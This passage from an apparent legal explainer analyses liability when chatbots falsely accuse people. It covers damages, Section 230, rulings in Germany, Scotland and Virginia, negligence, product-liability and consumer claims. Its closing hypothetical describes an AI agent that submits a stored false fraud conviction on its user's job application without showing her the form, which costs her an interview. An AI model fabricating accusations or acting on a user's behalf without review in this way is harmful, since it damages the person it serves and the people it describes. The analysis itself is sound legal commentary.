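### Harm

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages and wasn't seeking any, so his case would probably have failed even without the disclaimers. Starbuck alleges that he fears an attack on himself or his family. Google argued that Tennessee, where he lives, doesn't let courts presume damage from an accusation. Adams found that his allegations of emotional distress were enough under Tennessee law. Google didn't argue that his claim failed under Delaware law, so she didn't have to choose between the two states' laws.

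Lost business is usually easier to prove. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers canceled contracts after Google's AI falsely reported a state lawsuit against the company. A federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason.

A private person may have an advantage over Walters in claiming presumed damages. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency falsely told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The US Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice because the report didn't concern a public matter. An invented conviction in one applicant's file looks fairly similar, although some states require proof of damage anyway. English law is stricter. Since 2014, claimants have had to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious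 harm to their reputation, so distress alone isn't enough.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about her neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can usually sue her but not the network. The protection doesn't cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information.

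The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, explains why Section 230 doesn't protect companies from claims over AI-generated content. The model writes new sentences, so the company helps create them. It would be hard for a company to argue that its model only rearranges material from users and websites when the chatbot has invented a crime that appears nowhere in that material. Google's motion against Starbuck rested on publication, actual malice and damages, and Adams didn't have to decide whether Section 230 applied.

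Chatbot memory could make some cases harder to decide. If the accountant's brother uses her account to type a false accusation against her and the chatbot later repeats it word for word, he provided the information, and the company has a plausible defense. If he instead writes about himself and the chatbot turns his message into a claim about her, the company has created the false part.

### Germany, Scotland and Virginia

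A German court has held Google responsible for false AI Overviews. UTS (2026) reported in July that people who searched for two Munich publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" saw a summary that wrongly linked the companies to scams. The Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the court held that the summaries were new statements in their own right and that the sources they cited didn't support them. It rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly.

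The injunction took effect immediately, with fines of up to $285,000 for violations. Google had to pay 80 percent of the costs and the publishers had to pay the rest, which suggests that the publishers lost on some smaller points. ASIS International reports that the court denied free speech protection to statements produced by an algorithm, and that Google planned to appeal.

German civil law makes such orders easier to get because a claimant who only wants to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault. But in the publishers' case, people searching Google had seen the summaries, so the case doesn't help a user whose chatbot accused her in private. German criminal law treats some false accusations made only to the person accused as insults, but it requires intent, so it fits poorly when nobody at the company meant to say anything about her.

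Scots law used to let people sue for defamation even if nobody else received the statement, because it compensated hurt feelings as well as damage to reputation. The *Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021* ended this by requiring publication to someone else and serious harm to reputation. It took effect in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's users could never rely on the old rule. The Act also cut the time limit for suing from three years to one, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Defamation in the modern age*. Scottish courts can hear a case against a defendant from outside the UK only if Scotland is clearly the most appropriate place for it, according to The In-House Lawyer's *Developments in defamation*.

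In Virginia, a statement made only to the person it describes can't support a defamation claim, but Virginia CLE notes that it might support a claim for "insulting words", which doesn't require publication. That law covers insults that tend to provoke violence, so a user might try such a claim over an accusation of child abuse, but a wrong job title wouldn't qualify.

### Claims that don't need another reader

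If nobody else saw the statement, a user can still rely on data protection law where it applies. Her other options depend mainly on what she did or lost because of the false claim.

An ordinary negligence claim is strongest when the user is physically injured. Suppose a chatbot wrongly remembers that a user can eat peanuts and gives her a recipe that makes her seriously ill. She would still have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and that a reasonable design would have prevented the error. The company would argue that she should have checked the ingredients. If she only lost money or felt distressed, US courts are much less willing to find a duty of care, and they won't usually let a plaintiff avoid the limits of defamation law by relabeling a defamation claim as negligence.

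She might also claim negligent misrepresentation, which covers losses from relying on false information given carelessly. The claim rarely succeeds for statements about herself, since an accountant can't reasonably rely on being told that she is a nurse. It is stronger for facts she doesn't know offhand, such as an application deadline that the chatbot wrongly says has passed. Even then, the company would point to its disclaimer, and she would need to prove that she would otherwise have applied and probably succeeded.

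Product liability claims can succeed without proof of carelessness, but this area of law was designed for injuries from defective goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge reasoned that the company's app could be a product, at least where the complaint was about its design and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. A user could argue that a chatbot's memory feature was defective because it stored guesses about her as facts, but damage to her feelings or career would probably not be enough.

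The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It allows compensation for injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and some lost data, but not for damage to reputation.

Consumer law is the most promising option for a small loss without injury. If a company promises that deleting a memory stops its use and the chatbot keeps using it, a paying user can point to a specific broken promise. In the US, she would usually have to show that the promise misled her and cost her money, and an occasional mistake may not make the company's advertising false if it never promised perfection. EU rules on digital services can require the company to fix a service that doesn't match its description, and they cover many services that people get in exchange for personal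 data instead of money. The user would likely get a repair, a partial refund or the right to cancel, which may be enough if the chatbot got her hobby wrong but not if the error ended her career.

### One false memory, element by element

Suppose the accountant asks her chatbot, "A client of mine has a fraud conviction. Can he still work as a bookkeeper?" The memory feature stores "User has a fraud conviction." Months later, she has an agent complete a job application. The agent answers "Yes" to a question about convictions, adds "fraud" and submits the form without showing her that page. A recruiter reads it and cancels her interview.

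| Element | How it applies | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The recruiter read the claim, but the company will say that the accountant submitted it through her agent | Uncertain |
| Defamatory meaning | A fraud conviction would damage any accountant's reputation | Strong |
| Falsity | The conviction was her client's, and her original message proves it | Strong |
| Understood as fact | The form carried no AI disclaimer, and the recruiter acted on it | Strong |
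| Fault | She is a private person, but needs evidence that a reasonable system would have caught the error | Uncertain |
| Harm | The recruiter withdrew an interview because of the claim, though she might not have got the job | Fairly strong |
| Section 230 | She supplied a true statement about her client, and the system created the false one about her | Weak defense for the company |

Before the agent submitted the form, she had no defamation claim, because only she could see the entry. If she had reported the error to the company then, and the company had failed to correct it, her evidence of fault would now be much stronger.

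The accountant may not be able to take her case to court, because many chatbot companies' terms require US users to settle disputes through private arbitration. In 2024, a federal court sent *Battle v. Microsoft* to arbitration, a dispute over an AI-assisted search that had merged information about two men with similar names. Such a clause would probably apply to the accountant because her claim arises directly from her use of her own account, whereas Starbuck and Keene are suing over statements to other people.

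She should save the form, the memory entry and her original message, and ask the recruiter to confirm in writing what they read and why they withdrew the interview. She should also explain the mistake to the recruiter immediately. Getting the interview back next week would reduce her damages, but it would probably be worth more to her than a claim that takes years.
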